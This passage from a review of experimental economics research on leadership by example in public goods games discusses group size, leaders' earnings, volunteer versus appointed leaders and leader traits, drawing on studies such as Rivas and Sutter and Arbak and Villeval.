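| Gächter and colleagues, 2012 | 2 | 0.67 | 1/2 | Too weak |

In the three cases where leaders needed a matching rate of one half, followers offered about that or less. The regressions' higher figure of 0.7 could still be correct, because people who will meet again have more reason to respond to each other than people who fill in a table once. But a leader who expects back 0.7 tokens for each one she contributes is relying on the more optimistic figure.

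How much a leader raises the total depends on how much she gives. Taken at face value, the regression implies that followers give about 9% of their endowment when the leader gives nothing, and about 76% when she gives everything. In a group of four, she would have to give a little over 40% of hers to raise the group's average above the leaderless average of 38%. If followers respond less strongly than the regression implies, the leader's contribution has a smaller effect on the total, whether she gives a little or a lot.

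Leaders chosen at random include both generous and selfish people, so an average over appointed leaders mixes the two. A more recent experiment, *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information*, found that contributions were highest in groups with a pro-social leader, meaning one who puts weight on other people's earnings. Information about a player's own social value orientation, a measure of that weight, did not affect contributions. The result for pro-social leaders fits the pooled data, since a leader who gives more should get more from her followers, but it doesn't show how much a group gains from having a leader.

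### Group size

A leader in a larger group has more people to influence, but each follower makes up a smaller part of the total, and it is not obvious which matters more. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, a larger group makes contributing more rewarding for a leader whose followers respond, but her choice determines what they do in a narrower range of cases.

Their regressions and discussion indicate that a leader raises contributions less in larger groups, although the abstract of their paper states that the leader's effect increases with group size. People gave more in larger groups whether or not there was a leader. The coefficients imply that a leader adds 17 or 18 points in groups of three, 11 or 12 in groups of four, and roughly nothing in groups of six.

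Followers also responded less strongly to leaders in larger groups. The estimates suggest that they added about 0.75 to 0.8 tokens for each extra token the leader gave in groups of three, and 0.5 to 0.55 in groups of six. Leaders partly made up for this by giving more, around 10 percentage points more for each additional member.

These estimates rest on very little variation in group size. All the groups of three that can be compared with leaderless ones come from Eisenkopf's own experiments, and all the groups of four come from other researchers, so a difference between the two sizes could reflect anything else that differed between those experiments, such as the number of rounds or the size of the endowment. Only two experiments used groups of six, and their leaderless groups already gave 68% and 77%, which left a leader less room to raise contributions.

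The effect of group size is also hard to separate from the effect of the return on contributions. At an MPCR of 0.5, a contributed token is worth 1.5 tokens to a group of three and 3 tokens to a group of six. Cooperation is twice as productive in the larger group, which may be why people there gave so much without a leader. An experimenter can keep the value to the group constant by lowering the MPCR as the group grows, but then each contributor gets less of her own token back. Sahin and colleagues used an MPCR of 0.2 with six players, so a contributed token was worth only 1.2 tokens to the group.

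Eisenkopf and Kölpin's 2021 experiment is the only one in the table that varied group size directly. With the MPCR at 0.5 throughout, a leader raised contributions by 14 points in groups of three and lowered them by about 5 in groups of six. There were only 20 groups of six, 11 of them with a leader, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

Two other studies that Eichenseer reviews also suggest that examples have less effect in larger groups, though neither used the standard leader experiment. Komai and Grossman compared groups of three and nine in a related investment game, and found that followers in the larger groups ignored the leader's example more often. They had no leaderless groups, so their experiment can't show whether having a leader still helps a group of nine. Figuières, Masclet and Willinger had players contribute one after another, each seeing what earlier players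 had given. Groups of four gave more this way than when they all chose at once, though the evidence was weak (significant only at the 10% level). Groups of eight did not give significantly more.

None of this tells us much about groups of dozens or hundreds. The largest group in the pooled data had six members.

### Rotating leaders and other orders of play

Both meta-analyses associate a rotating leader with lower contributions, although Güth and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested rotation directly. The pooled data include only the fixed-leader groups from that study, so they leave out this test. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, part of the shortfall came from followers, who gave 6 to 10 points less under a rotating leader than under a fixed leader who gave the same amount. One possible reason is that a fixed leader can build trust over several rounds, while a rotating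 leader starts with whatever trust the previous leaders left.

Other orders of play have produced mixed results. In a 2017 experiment that Eichenseer describes, Cartwright, Lovett and Stepanova let one follower contribute after the leader and before everyone else. Groups gave more than they did with a leader alone, but the difference was again significant only at the 10% level. Seeing one player follow the leader may reassure the others that they will not be the only ones to do so.

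Having more people go first does not necessarily raise contributions. When three players contributed openly and a fourth chose after seeing their contributions, groups gave no more than when all four chose at the same time. The three first movers face the same uncertainty about one another as they would without a leader, and their example can influence only one person.

Helland, Hovi and Sælen let the leader contribute first and then add more after seeing what her followers had given, so she could reward cooperation without risking everything at the start. In two further versions, she pledged in advance how her final contribution would depend on theirs, and the pledge was binding in one version and non-binding in the other. When members had equal endowments and returns, none of the three versions raised average contributions significantly above those in groups whose leader contributed only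 once, before the others.

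## Followers who give less than the leader, and what leaders then do

Followers usually give less than their leader and so earn more than she does, but she may still earn more than she would have in a group without a leader.

### What the leader earns

In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, leaders gave about 60% of their endowment, followers 48% and members of leaderless groups 38%. With four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, the payoff formula gives:

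| Player | Gives | Earns |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 | 24.3 |
| Each follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |
| Member of a leaderless group | 7.6 | 24.6 |

These earnings are only an illustration. The first two percentages come from 14 studies and the third from 11, and the studies used different group sizes and returns.

The leader earns 2.4 points less than each follower, a gap called the leader's curse, but only 0.2 points less than a member of a leaderless group. She gives 4.4 tokens more than that member, which lowers her earnings by 2.6 points after counting her own share of the return. Her three followers each give 2 tokens more than they would without a leader, and her share of the return on those 6 tokens is 2.4 points, which makes up for almost all of her loss. If they had ignored her and given 7.6 tokens each, she would have earned 21.9 points. The group earns about 6 points more in total than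 a leaderless group, and the followers get all of the gain.

On average, then, a leader roughly breaks even, but results vary widely between experiments. The next table applies the payoff formula to the average contributions that Eisenkopf and Kölpin list for each experiment, as if every player had received 20 tokens. It leaves out Yu and Kocher's experiment, in which players had different returns, and Moxnes and van der Heijden's, in which the leaders did not choose freely.

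| Experiment | Players | Leader earns | Follower earns | Member of a leaderless group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenkopf and Walter | 3 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Eisenkopf | 3 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, small groups | 3 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Dannenberg | 4 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 24.2 |
| Güth and colleagues | 4 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 24.8 |
| Gächter and Renner | 4 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
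| Sahin and colleagues | 6 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 4 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Rivas and Sutter | 4 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, large groups | 6 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.9 |

Leaders earned less than their followers in all ten comparisons. Compared with members of leaderless groups, they earned more by about a point or more in three, about the same in two, and 1.6 to 4.2 points less in five. The three clear gains all come from Eisenkopf's experiments with groups of three. On the pooled average, leaders were roughly no worse off than people without a leader, but in most of the experiments they were worse off. Many of the experiments had too few groups to measure the difference well.

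Most of the variation in earnings, as in total contributions, comes from the leaderless groups. The leader earned between 24.4 and 24.8 points in seven of the ten comparisons. Someone deciding whether to lead should probably worry more about how much the group would give without a leader than about followers giving less than the leader does.

### Very generous examples

A more generous leader does not necessarily get more from her followers. In Moxnes and van der Heijden's *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, players contributed by putting tokens into a harmless project that paid them less than a harmful one. Leaders gave 85% of their 20 tokens, but their followers gave only 25%, up from 14% without a leader.

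*Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) follows an earlier experiment in which the leaders were confederates told to set very good examples. In the later experiment, the experimenters drew the leaders at random from the participants and let them choose what example to set. Nineteen groups of five students in Bergen played 20 rounds. For each token contributed, the giver lost 0.2 points and each of the other four members gained 0.1.

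With those payoffs, a leader who gave 85% while her followers gave 25% would earn about 2.6 points a round, and each follower about 6.2. She would earn more if nobody contributed, because everyone would then get 4. The group would still earn more in total with her than without a leader, since members of a leaderless group giving 14% would earn about 4.5 each. Moxnes and van der Heijden found that total earnings were significantly higher with a leader.

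The two experiments suggest that most of the confederates' generosity did not increase what their followers gave. In the first ten rounds, the confederates contributed about 17 tokens a round and their followers 4.6. Leaders who chose freely and had the same costs as everyone else contributed 5.2 tokens, and their followers gave 4.5. Van der Heijden and Moxnes infer that the effect of an example levels off, so two countries that each make half the effort might achieve more than one that makes the full effort.

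The comparison is suggestive, but the confederates also differed from the other leaders by giving almost the same amount in every round, whatever their followers did. A follower might contribute to keep his leader generous, but he loses that reason once he notices that she will give 17 tokens anyway. The low response may therefore reflect how predictable the confederates were as well as how much they gave.

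### Examples that cost the leader nothing

Van der Heijden and Moxnes designed the later experiment to find out whether followers care what it costs the leader to set an example. Each group played ten rounds in which the leader had the same costs as her followers and ten in which contributing cost her nothing. Everyone knew which version they were playing. About half the groups played the costly version first.

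| Rounds | Cost of contributing to the leader | Leader gives | Each follower gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Same as for followers | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 1–10 | None | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| 11–20 | Same as for followers | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 11–20 | None | 8.0 | 2.9 |

Leaders gave nearly twice as much when giving was free to them, but their followers did not give significantly more. In a regression on all the rounds, followers added about 0.20 tokens for each token from a leader who paid for it and 0.08 for each token from a leader who did not, a statistically significant difference. Of the 76 followers, 53 gave exactly what their leader gave more often when her contribution was costly, and 15 did so more often when it was free.

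Inequality aversion can explain this. If everyone contributed all 20 tokens in the free version, the leader would earn 12 points and each follower 8. A follower who copies her therefore earns less than she does, whereas one who copies a leader with the same costs earns as much as the leader.

Followers responded more strongly to costly examples, but the leader still lost points by setting them. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) had calculated in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* that a leader with the same costs as her followers breaks even if each follower adds half a token for each token she adds. At a response of 0.20 tokens, a token that cost her 0.2 points brought back only 0.08.

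A country leading on climate policy can make expensive cuts at home or buy cheap emission permits abroad. The experiment suggests that other countries would respond more strongly to each tonne of expensive cuts, but permits may still be the better choice because the same money buys more tonnes abroad. In the experiment, groups contributed significantly more in total when leading was free, mostly because the leaders themselves gave more.

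### Followers watch one another

A leader's influence also depends on what her followers have seen each other contribute. Gächter and Renner showed each follower the leader's contribution, then asked them to guess the average contribution of the other two followers.

When the leader gave more, followers expected more of one another and contributed more themselves. Her effect on their expectations was especially important in the first round. After that, they put more weight on the other followers' past contributions than on the leader's current one. People with the same expectations contributed the same amount whether or not they had a leader, which suggests that an example works largely by changing what followers expect of each other.

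This makes a bad start hard to correct. Suppose each follower gives what he expects the other followers to give, and he expects one third of the leader's current contribution plus two thirds of what each follower gave last time. In the standard game, the leader opens with 5 tokens, her followers do the same, and everyone earns 23 points. She then switches to 20 tokens. The followers give only 10 each, and her earnings fall to 20 points. If she gives 20 again, they give 13.3 each and she earns 24, more than she earned in the first round.

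A leader who gave up after one bad round would never see that improvement. If she had opened with 20 tokens and her followers had matched her, everyone would have earned 32 points from the first round. Real followers tend to give somewhat less than they expect from others, so changing course late would work more slowly than in this example and might not raise her earnings at all.

Gächter and Renner think this helps explain why corruption and tax evasion persist. An honest official who takes over a corrupt department can change her own behaviour at once, but her staff have spent years watching each other take bribes, and she cannot undo that experience by setting a good example for a month.

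A leader may lose influence even within a single round if followers act one after another. In *Vanishing leadership and declining reciprocity in a sequential contribution experiment*, Figuières, Masclet and Willinger (2012) report that moving in sequence raised contributions only when players could see what earlier players had given, and that the effect of leadership vanished within the round, plausibly because later players could see several contributions, not just the leader's.

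### Whether leaders withdraw

A leader may stop setting an example if her followers keep giving less than she does. In van der Heijden and Moxnes's experiment, leaders in both the free and costly versions tended to reduce their contributions after the first round, towards what their followers were giving. In the first round, leaders in the free version gave almost 15 tokens on average, and 11 of the 19 gave all 20. Leaders in the costly version gave almost 10 on average, and four gave all 20.

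Giving cost leaders nothing in the free version, and cutting back lost them a little money because followers then gave slightly less. Leaders may have cut back because they disliked making their followers richer than themselves. To earn the same as the average follower, they would have had to give 14.4 tokens in groups that played the free version first and 8.7 in groups that played it second. They gave 9.4 and 8.0, so this explanation better fits the groups that played it second.

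Leaders may also have given less to punish low contributors, since they had no other way to do so. Their contributions varied more from round to round than followers' did, and they gave less after rounds in which followers had given less. Van der Heijden and Moxnes describe the punishment explanation as speculative.

The pooled data are more reassuring, because leaders did not cut back faster than followers. In groups with a leader, contributions fell by about 0.7 percentage points of the endowment per round. Leaders began about 10 points above their followers, and the gap changed by less than a tenth of a point per round. The estimate assumes a steady trend, so it could miss a sharp fall after the first round like the one in Bergen. It also can't show whether leaders cut back in response to followers or the reverse.

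Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model suggests why a leader might carry on although others free-ride. If the conditional cooperators will copy whatever she does, she has to compare her earnings with what she would get if cooperation collapsed. She does better by contributing as long as the share of free-riders she expects among the others is below

(MPCR × N − 1) / (α + MPCR × (N − 1))

where α is how strongly she dislikes being behind. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, the limit is 50% if being behind doesn't bother her and 30% if α is 0.8. Her concern for people who earn less than she does is not part of the formula, so a selfish leader should also continue.

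Suppose two followers match the leader's 20 tokens and the third gives nothing. She earns 24 points and the free-rider earns 44. If everyone stopped giving, she would earn only 20, so stopping out of annoyance would lose her 4 points. A leader with an α of 0.8 would stop anyway, because being 20 points behind the free-rider bothers her as much as losing 5.3 points.

Contributions fell faster without a leader, at about 1.2 percentage points a round. The difference implies that a leader becomes more valuable the longer the game lasts, but if Eisenkopf and Walter's study is excluded, it is only 0.2 or 0.3 points a round and could easily be due to chance.

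It is safer to conclude that an example raises contributions but doesn't stop their decline. The same seems to hold when people volunteer to lead. Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2016) found in *Who are the voluntary leaders?* that volunteers always gave more than their followers, but contributions still fell as usual. None of these experiments lasted long. Those in the pooled data ran for 10 to 20 rounds in one sitting, so they don't show whether a leader would keep up a costly example for years.

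### Paying the leader

Most participants do not want to be the leader, as Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024) note in *Pre-Election Communication in Public Good Games with Endogenous Leaders*. Paying leaders is an obvious remedy. Based on the pooled averages, an extra 2.4 points a round would make the leader's earnings equal to her followers'.

Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2016) tested fixed payments to leaders in *Leadership and Incentives*. According to Bruttel and colleagues, high payments reduced contributions to the public good, and payment also attracted less pro-social people to the role. Because the payment is fixed, a leader in the standard game still loses 0.6 points on every token she contributes, so someone who takes the role for the money may contribute little.

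Followers may also respond less to a well-paid leader. If the leader in the pooled example received an extra 10 points, she would earn 34.3 and each follower 26.7. A follower who gave more would fall further behind her, so fairness would no longer give him a reason to match her. Bruttel and colleagues conclude instead that concerns about final earnings and kindness matter less in this setting. But inequality aversion would predict that high pay has a harmful effect. The problem may also be limited to high payments. A payment that only made up for the leader's curse would leave her level with her followers, who would have less reason to resent it.

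## Volunteer leaders and appointed leaders

The pooled experiments assigned leaders at random, so many of them led only because they had to. Outside the laboratory, people who set an example have usually chosen to. Groups often give more under a volunteer than under an appointed leader, for at least three possible reasons. Volunteers may be more generous and so contribute more themselves. Followers may see volunteering as a kindness and repay it by giving more than they would after the same contribution from an appointed leader. Or people may be more willing to volunteer in groups that are already cooperative.

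### The same order of leaders, chosen and imposed

Rivas and Sutter (2011), in *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games*, found that groups gave significantly more when leaders volunteered than when the experimenters imposed them. Their 2008 working paper describes the design. In 17 groups of four, any member could contribute first during the opening 60 seconds of a round. The other three saw that contribution and then chose theirs simultaneously. If nobody went first, all four chose simultaneously.

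Another 14 groups had to copy the order in which those volunteers had led. If the second member of a volunteer group had led in round 5, the second member of the matching group had to lead in that round too. The table shows average contributions over 16 rounds in all six versions of the experiment.

| Leader | Groups | Average contribution out of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed, in the order copied from the volunteers | 14 | 8.7 |
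| None | 14 | 10.0 |
| Appointed, contributes last | 18 | 10.9 |
| Appointed, can reward a follower | 19 | 14.2 |
| Volunteer | 17 | 15.7 |
| Appointed, can exclude a follower | 14 | 20.8 |

Members gave 80% more under volunteers than under appointed leaders who led in the same order. The students did not choose which version they played, so both versions should have had about the same mix of cooperators, and group makeup can't easily explain the difference. It could explain why Rivas and Sutter found that the 11 groups with a volunteer in every round gave more than the 6 groups that sometimes had none.

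The 80% figure may overstate what volunteering adds, because the appointed leaders did unusually badly. Their groups gave 35% of the endowment, less than groups with no leader. In Güth and colleagues' experiment, which used the same endowment and return, groups with a fixed appointed leader gave 52%. The volunteers' groups gave 63%, which is 11 percentage points more than Güth's groups, compared with 28 points more than the appointed leaders' groups in the table.

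Rivas and Sutter's regression implies that volunteers gave about 18 tokens and their followers 15, while appointed leaders gave 12 and their followers 8. Followers of volunteers gave about 7 tokens more, after seeing an example 6 tokens larger. At the matching rate of 0.7 from the pooled data, the larger example would account for about 4 of the 7 tokens. Gratitude to the volunteer could account for the rest, but members also stayed together for 16 rounds, and a generous start may have led them to expect more of each other even if they didn't care how the leader got the role.

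Haigner and Wakolbinger (2010), in *To lead or not to lead*, likewise found that groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups with involuntary ones. In each group, one randomly drawn member chose whether to lead. Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger (2012), in *Who are the Voluntary Leaders?*, note that only 5 of these 18 members chose to lead, so the result depends on very few volunteers.

In Haigner and Wakolbinger's experiment, a member who chose to contribute last did not undermine cooperation. In Rivas and Sutter's, a leader who had to contribute last made no significant difference, so contributing in sequence does not help unless followers see the leader's contribution before they choose. Groups could vote to keep a leader who went last if all four members agreed. Only 11% did so in the first vote and 17% in the second, while 41% and then 59% of the volunteer groups kept the option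 of volunteering.

### Whether followers respond to the choice or the amount

*Voluntary leadership* (Arbak and Villeval, 2013) found no sign that followers reward a leader for volunteering. In the experiment, 141 students in Lyon played 30 rounds in groups of three, with new groups every round, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. Each member could offer to go first and name an amount to contribute. If several offered, a random draw picked one, and the others became followers and could change their amounts. In some sessions, the experimenters appointed the leader at random for the middle ten rounds.

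| Leader | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Each member gives if nobody leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 12.0 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Appointed | 9.7 | 5.0 | – |

Volunteers offered 2.3 tokens more than appointed leaders gave, but their followers gave only half a token more than appointed leaders' followers did. In Arbak and Villeval's regressions, followers responded more strongly to appointed leaders than to volunteers.

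They think this is because volunteering changes who is left to follow. Suppose a group has one cooperator, who would give 20 tokens as a leader and match any leader as a follower, and two selfish players, who give nothing as followers. If the cooperator volunteers, she gives 20 and her followers give nothing. If the experimenter appoints one of the selfish players, and he gives 10 in the hope that others will give too, the cooperator matches him. The group gives 20 tokens either way, but the volunteer appears to have no influence and the appointed leader appears to have a good deal.

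The Lyon data fit this explanation. Volunteers who lost the draw gave an average of 10.2 tokens as followers, while people who had chosen to follow gave 2.9.

Comparing the same kind of follower under both kinds of leader partly solves this problem. As followers, participants who seldom offered to lead gave 3.0 tokens under both volunteer and appointed leaders. Those who offered often gave 8.0 under volunteers and 7.3 under appointed leaders, and those in between gave 7.4 and 5.1. The last two groups may have given more under volunteers because volunteers contributed more. Those who seldom offered, and so were nearly always followers, seem to have responded neither to the leader's choice to volunteer nor to the larger contribution.

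Relying on volunteers also left about 43% of groups without a leader, as only about a quarter of participants offered to lead in a typical round. Groups with a volunteer gave 7.7 tokens per member, more than the 6.6 in groups with an appointed leader. Including the groups where nobody volunteered lowers the 7.7 average to about 5.2. The comparison is rough because appointed leaders played only the middle ten rounds, but it suggests that appointing a leader every time can produce higher contributions than waiting for a volunteer.

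Rivas and Sutter's groups rarely faced this problem, since someone volunteered in 97% of rounds. This probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Arbak and Villeval suggest instead that their own rules held volunteers back by allowing only one leader per group, but the rules in Rivas and Sutter's working paper also let only one member go first. It may matter more that Rivas and Sutter's groups stayed together, so a leader could benefit in later rounds from the cooperation she had started. Their members could also watch the clock and step in if nobody else did, whereas Arbak and Villeval's students in Lyon had to decide without knowing whether anyone else would volunteer.

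### Who volunteers

Préget and colleagues measured how cooperative their 40 participants in Montpellier were before giving them a chance to lead. The participants first filled in the kind of table that Fischbacher and colleagues used. Fifteen were conditional cooperators, nine were free-riders and the other 16 fitted neither description. All 40 then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, under the same 60-second rule as Rivas and Sutter's volunteers.

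Someone volunteered to lead in 191 of the 200 rounds, on average after less than ten seconds. Conditional cooperators led in 32% of rounds and free-riders in 16%. The gap grew to about 24 percentage points when Préget and colleagues adjusted for other differences between people. These rates depend on speed as well as willingness, because a slower volunteer lost the chance to lead.

Volunteers gave an average of 12.8 tokens out of 20, and their followers gave 7.2. Generous people were more likely to volunteer, which explains part of the gap, but going first also changed what people gave. Free-riders gave significantly less than conditional cooperators when following, but not when leading. A selfish person has reason to give more as a leader, because only a leader's contribution can get the others to give more. A volunteer's generous contribution is therefore weak evidence that she would cooperate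 if someone else led.

The theoretical model in Huck and Rey-Biel's *Endogenous Leadership in Teams* (2006) shows how a leader can emerge by choice in a team whose members dislike putting in more or less effort than one another. If followers conform in this way, even someone who cares only about her own earnings may want to go first.

In Lyon, earnings can explain some of the volunteering but not all. Volunteers earned 19.5 points a round on average, slightly less than the 20 they started with, while their followers earned 25.8. Members of groups without a leader earned 20.8. In the first ten rounds, the two followers' combined contribution averaged 1.25 times the leader's, enough for her to profit. The ratio fell to 0.75 in the last ten, yet about a fifth of participants still offered to lead. At the start of the session, frequent volunteers had also given about twice as much to charity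 as people who seldom volunteered, which supports the view that volunteers are more generous.

Volunteers' behavior after losing the draw is harder to interpret. They cut their contribution in 41% of the 242 cases and raised it in 22%. Arbak and Villeval suggest that some, mostly men, had wanted to look like leaders and lost interest when nobody would see them lead. But people who had volunteered in order to get followers to contribute more would also have cut their contributions, because a follower's contribution can't influence anyone in that round.

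Volunteering also depends on the rest of the group. In some rounds, the students in Lyon could see whether each of their partners had given more or less than average to charity. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to offer to lead if both partners had given less than average, and those who did volunteer contributed less. People were also more likely to offer to lead again if their last followers had responded well. Groups with a volunteer may therefore give more partly because people tend to volunteer when the others have already shown that they are willing to give.

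Comparisons between rounds with and without a volunteer are unreliable. In Montpellier, members gave only 1.4 tokens each when nobody led, and Préget and colleagues think the lack of a volunteer discouraged them. But most of those rounds came near the end of the game, when contributions are low anyway, and they may also have occurred in groups that had already stopped cooperating.

### Choosing the order of play

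In the experiments with a known return, volunteering could cost the leader money. *After You*, by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, studied a case in which both players had a reason to want a leader. The players had the same choice as in the signalling experiment, and only the leader would learn whether contributing paid each of them 0, 30 or 60 pence. Before she learned this, both players voted on whether the follower would see her choice, and he saw it only if both voted yes.

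Of the 432 pairs, 81% chose to play in sequence. Followers voted for it 99% of the time and leaders 82%. If both players are selfish, each can expect to earn about 73 pence a round when the leader's choice is visible. When it is hidden, the leader can expect 47 pence and the follower 59. In the experiment, leaders earned 67 pence and followers 71 when the choice was visible, and 53 and 54 pence when it was hidden.

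A leader who voted to hide her choice usually gave up money, since her follower almost always voted to show it. Potters and colleagues suggest that people may instinctively fear that others will use information against them. Experience may also have mattered. The 11 leaders who voted to hide their choice at some point in the second half of the session had seen followers match 79% of their contributions in the first half, compared with 87% for the other 13.

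Potters and colleagues also compared these pairs with pairs whose order the experimenters had fixed.

| Leader's choice | Contributions per pair when players voted | Contributions per pair when experimenters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Hidden | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Agreeing to have a leader added little to the effect of having one. The difference in the first row was not significant, but the difference in the second row was. When leaders saw an amount of 60 pence, at which even a selfish player gains by contributing, they contributed 98% of the time if the experimenters had hidden their choice but only 69% of the time after a failed vote. The players who caused a failed vote may have been less cooperative to begin with, or the disagreement may have made both players less willing to help each other. Across all votes, the pairs that voted averaged about 1.02 contributions,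 slightly fewer than pairs that had to play in sequence.

Players in Varian's game have conflicting interests over who contributes first, because the player who values the public good more gains by committing to give little, which leaves her partner worse off. Nosenzo and Sefton let players in that game choose when to contribute. *Endogenous move structure and voluntary provision of public goods*, the 2009 version of their study, shows that the predicted order of moves depends on what a player commits to by going early.

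Under one rule, called observable delay, players announce whether they will contribute early or late before they choose amounts. In the earlier example, player 1 is the keener player and wants to go first. Player 2 wants to prevent this, and can do so by announcing that he will go early. Then either both choose at the same time or player 2 goes first, and in both cases player 1 funds the whole project.

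The other rule, called action commitment, requires anyone who goes early to choose an amount immediately. Under this rule, player 2 does best to wait. If player 1 waits too, they choose at the same time and he can leave her to fund the project. If she has already contributed, he can adjust to what she gave. But she can predict that he will wait, so she commits to giving nothing and leaves him to fund it. The harmful order should therefore appear only under action commitment.

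Players behaved similarly under both rules, avoiding the harmful order and tending to delay. The earlier experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues suggests why. Second movers sometimes punished a low first contribution, and a player who contributes a large amount early may end up paying for nearly everything. Nosenzo and Sefton also show that the predicted order changes if players care about unequal payoffs. In *After You*, by contrast, playing in sequence made both players better off and left them with nearly equal earnings, so neither had much reason to avoid it.

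### What random appointment can and cannot show

Appointing leaders at random shows what happens when an average person has to set an example. Many of these people would not have chosen to lead. Thirteen of the 18 people to whom Haigner and Wakolbinger offered the role turned it down, and the students in Lyon passed up about three quarters of their chances to lead. The average effect of an appointed leader may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of people who want the role. Those people usually give more, but the followers who remain when they lead may be less cooperative.

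Rivas and Sutter compared groups whose members could volunteer to lead with groups whose members could not. The comparison shows what a group gains from allowing volunteers, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from the volunteers' larger contributions and how much from followers' reactions to their choice to volunteer.

The draw among volunteers in Lyon gives better evidence of how people respond to the amount a leader contributes. When two members offered to lead, the group saw the contribution of only one, chosen at random. The volunteer who lost the draw gave about half a token more for each extra token from the leader. In a group of three with an MPCR of 0.5, a leader breaks even on an extra token if each follower gives exactly half a token more, so even followers who had been willing to lead responded only just strongly enough to cover the leader's cost.

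A direct test of whether volunteering itself affects followers would have to keep the leaders the same and vary what followers know. An experimenter could ask participants whether they want to lead, pick leaders only from those who say yes, and tell half of the groups that their leader volunteered. The other groups would learn only how much their leader contributed. Any difference between followers who saw the same contribution would then come from knowing that the leader had chosen to go first. Neither Rivas and Sutter nor Arbak and Villeval ran such a test.

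## Which leaders are followed: traits, status and stake in the project

A leader can get more out of a group by giving more herself or by having more influence, meaning that followers respond more to each token she gives. Suppose one leader gives 16 tokens and each follower adds half a token for each of hers, while another gives 10 and each follower adds 0.8. Both get 8 tokens from each follower, but the second has more influence. The volunteers in Lyon gave more than appointed leaders but did not have more influence. Most research on leaders' traits also explains who gives more or who is willing to go first, rather than who has more influence.

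### Cooperative leaders

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues found in *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (2008, published in 2012) that groups do best under "reciprocators", leaders who are inclined to return cooperation. This study is the two-player experiment in Eichenseer's comparison of matching rates. Reciprocators gave more than selfish leaders, partly because they were more optimistic about others' cooperation. Players tended to expect others to be like themselves, as did the participants in Blanco and colleagues' experiment.

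Optimism alone could make a large difference to how much a leader gave. The break-even matching rate in this game was about one half, so a leader who cared only about money should have given everything if she expected a rate of 0.6 and nothing if she expected 0.4. But after controlling for expectations, Gächter and colleagues found that reciprocators still gave more than selfish leaders, and they attribute much of the difference to social motives. Followers' actual matching rate was below one half, so a selfish leader with accurate expectations would have given nothing.

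Followers filled in their response tables in advance, so a reciprocating leader could not get larger contributions from them than a selfish leader who gave the same amount. Groups led by reciprocators did better because those leaders gave more.

Expectations also mattered in Yu and Kocher's experiment in Munich. In the 11 groups whose appointed leaders got a high return from the project, the first leader's contribution correlated at 0.92 with her guess about the follower who got the same return, but at only 0.53 with a separate measure of her concern for other people's earnings. First leaders gave 17.8 tokens on average in the six groups that went on to contribute the most, and 7.8 in the other five. However, there were very few leaders, and they stated their guesses after contributing, so some may have chosen guesses that justified their contributions.

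### People who take the initiative

In *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010) studied a game in which someone has to work out what a good example would be, whereas in a public goods game everyone can see it. Two players each choose a number from 2 to 100. The player with the lower number wins that many points and the other gets nothing. If they choose the same number, they split the points. The 96 students in Konstanz played 30 rounds in groups of eight, with new pairs every round, and saw all eight numbers after each round.

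Players undercut one another until the prizes were small. Then someone would jump to a very high number, often 100, which was almost certain to lose that round. Many of the others followed, and prizes rose for a while. Bruttel and Fischbacher counted 39 students as leaders because they made such a jump, and 16 of them were the first in their group to do so.

Leaders earned less than the other players. The first leaders earned 524 points, later leaders 576 and everyone else 643. Leaders predicted the next round's average number well and, if anything, guessed about 4 points too low, so they had not expected too much of their followers. This conflicts with the idea that leaders are simply optimists, although it comes from a different game in which leaders had already watched the others play.

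Concern for the group explains more. Before the main game, students chose three times whether to give up a point to make another person 2 to 4 points richer, which would leave them with less than that person. The first leaders did so almost two-thirds of the time, and the other students less than a third of the time. Leaders also liked to be noticed. Players could pay 10 points to show their seat number next to their choice, and leaders did this in about 16% of the rounds they led, compared with less than 1% for players who never led.

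Leaders who showed their seat number may also have set a more effective example. After they did so, 66% of players raised their numbers, compared with 48% when the leader stayed anonymous. But only three groups had leaders of both kinds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Men made up 75% of the first leaders and 37% of the students who never led. The gap was no longer significant once Bruttel and Fischbacher controlled for scores on a short test of whether people stop to think before answering. Players knew one another only by seat number, if at all, so the result does not show whether people follow men more readily than women.

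The link between leading and generosity is the best supported of these findings, because frequent volunteers in Lyon also gave more to charity. The rest depend on 12 independent groups and many tests, so some are probably due to chance. The journal article, *Taking the initiative. What characterizes leaders?* (2013), again reports that leaders were more generous and no less averse to risk. It also reports that they were more patient and more likely to believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. People who led in the game also tended to take the initiative in real life.

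### Elected leaders in Bolivia

Status could make followers respond more strongly to the same gift. Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, describe two accounts of how status might work. In Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), followers like to be associated with people of high status. Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010) treat status as a position in a network, where more people watch someone at the centre. A central leader can therefore bring in more without having a stronger effect on anyone. For example, a leader whose gift is seen by nine people, each adding 0.2 tokens for every token she gives, brings in as much as a leader seen by three people who each add 0.6.

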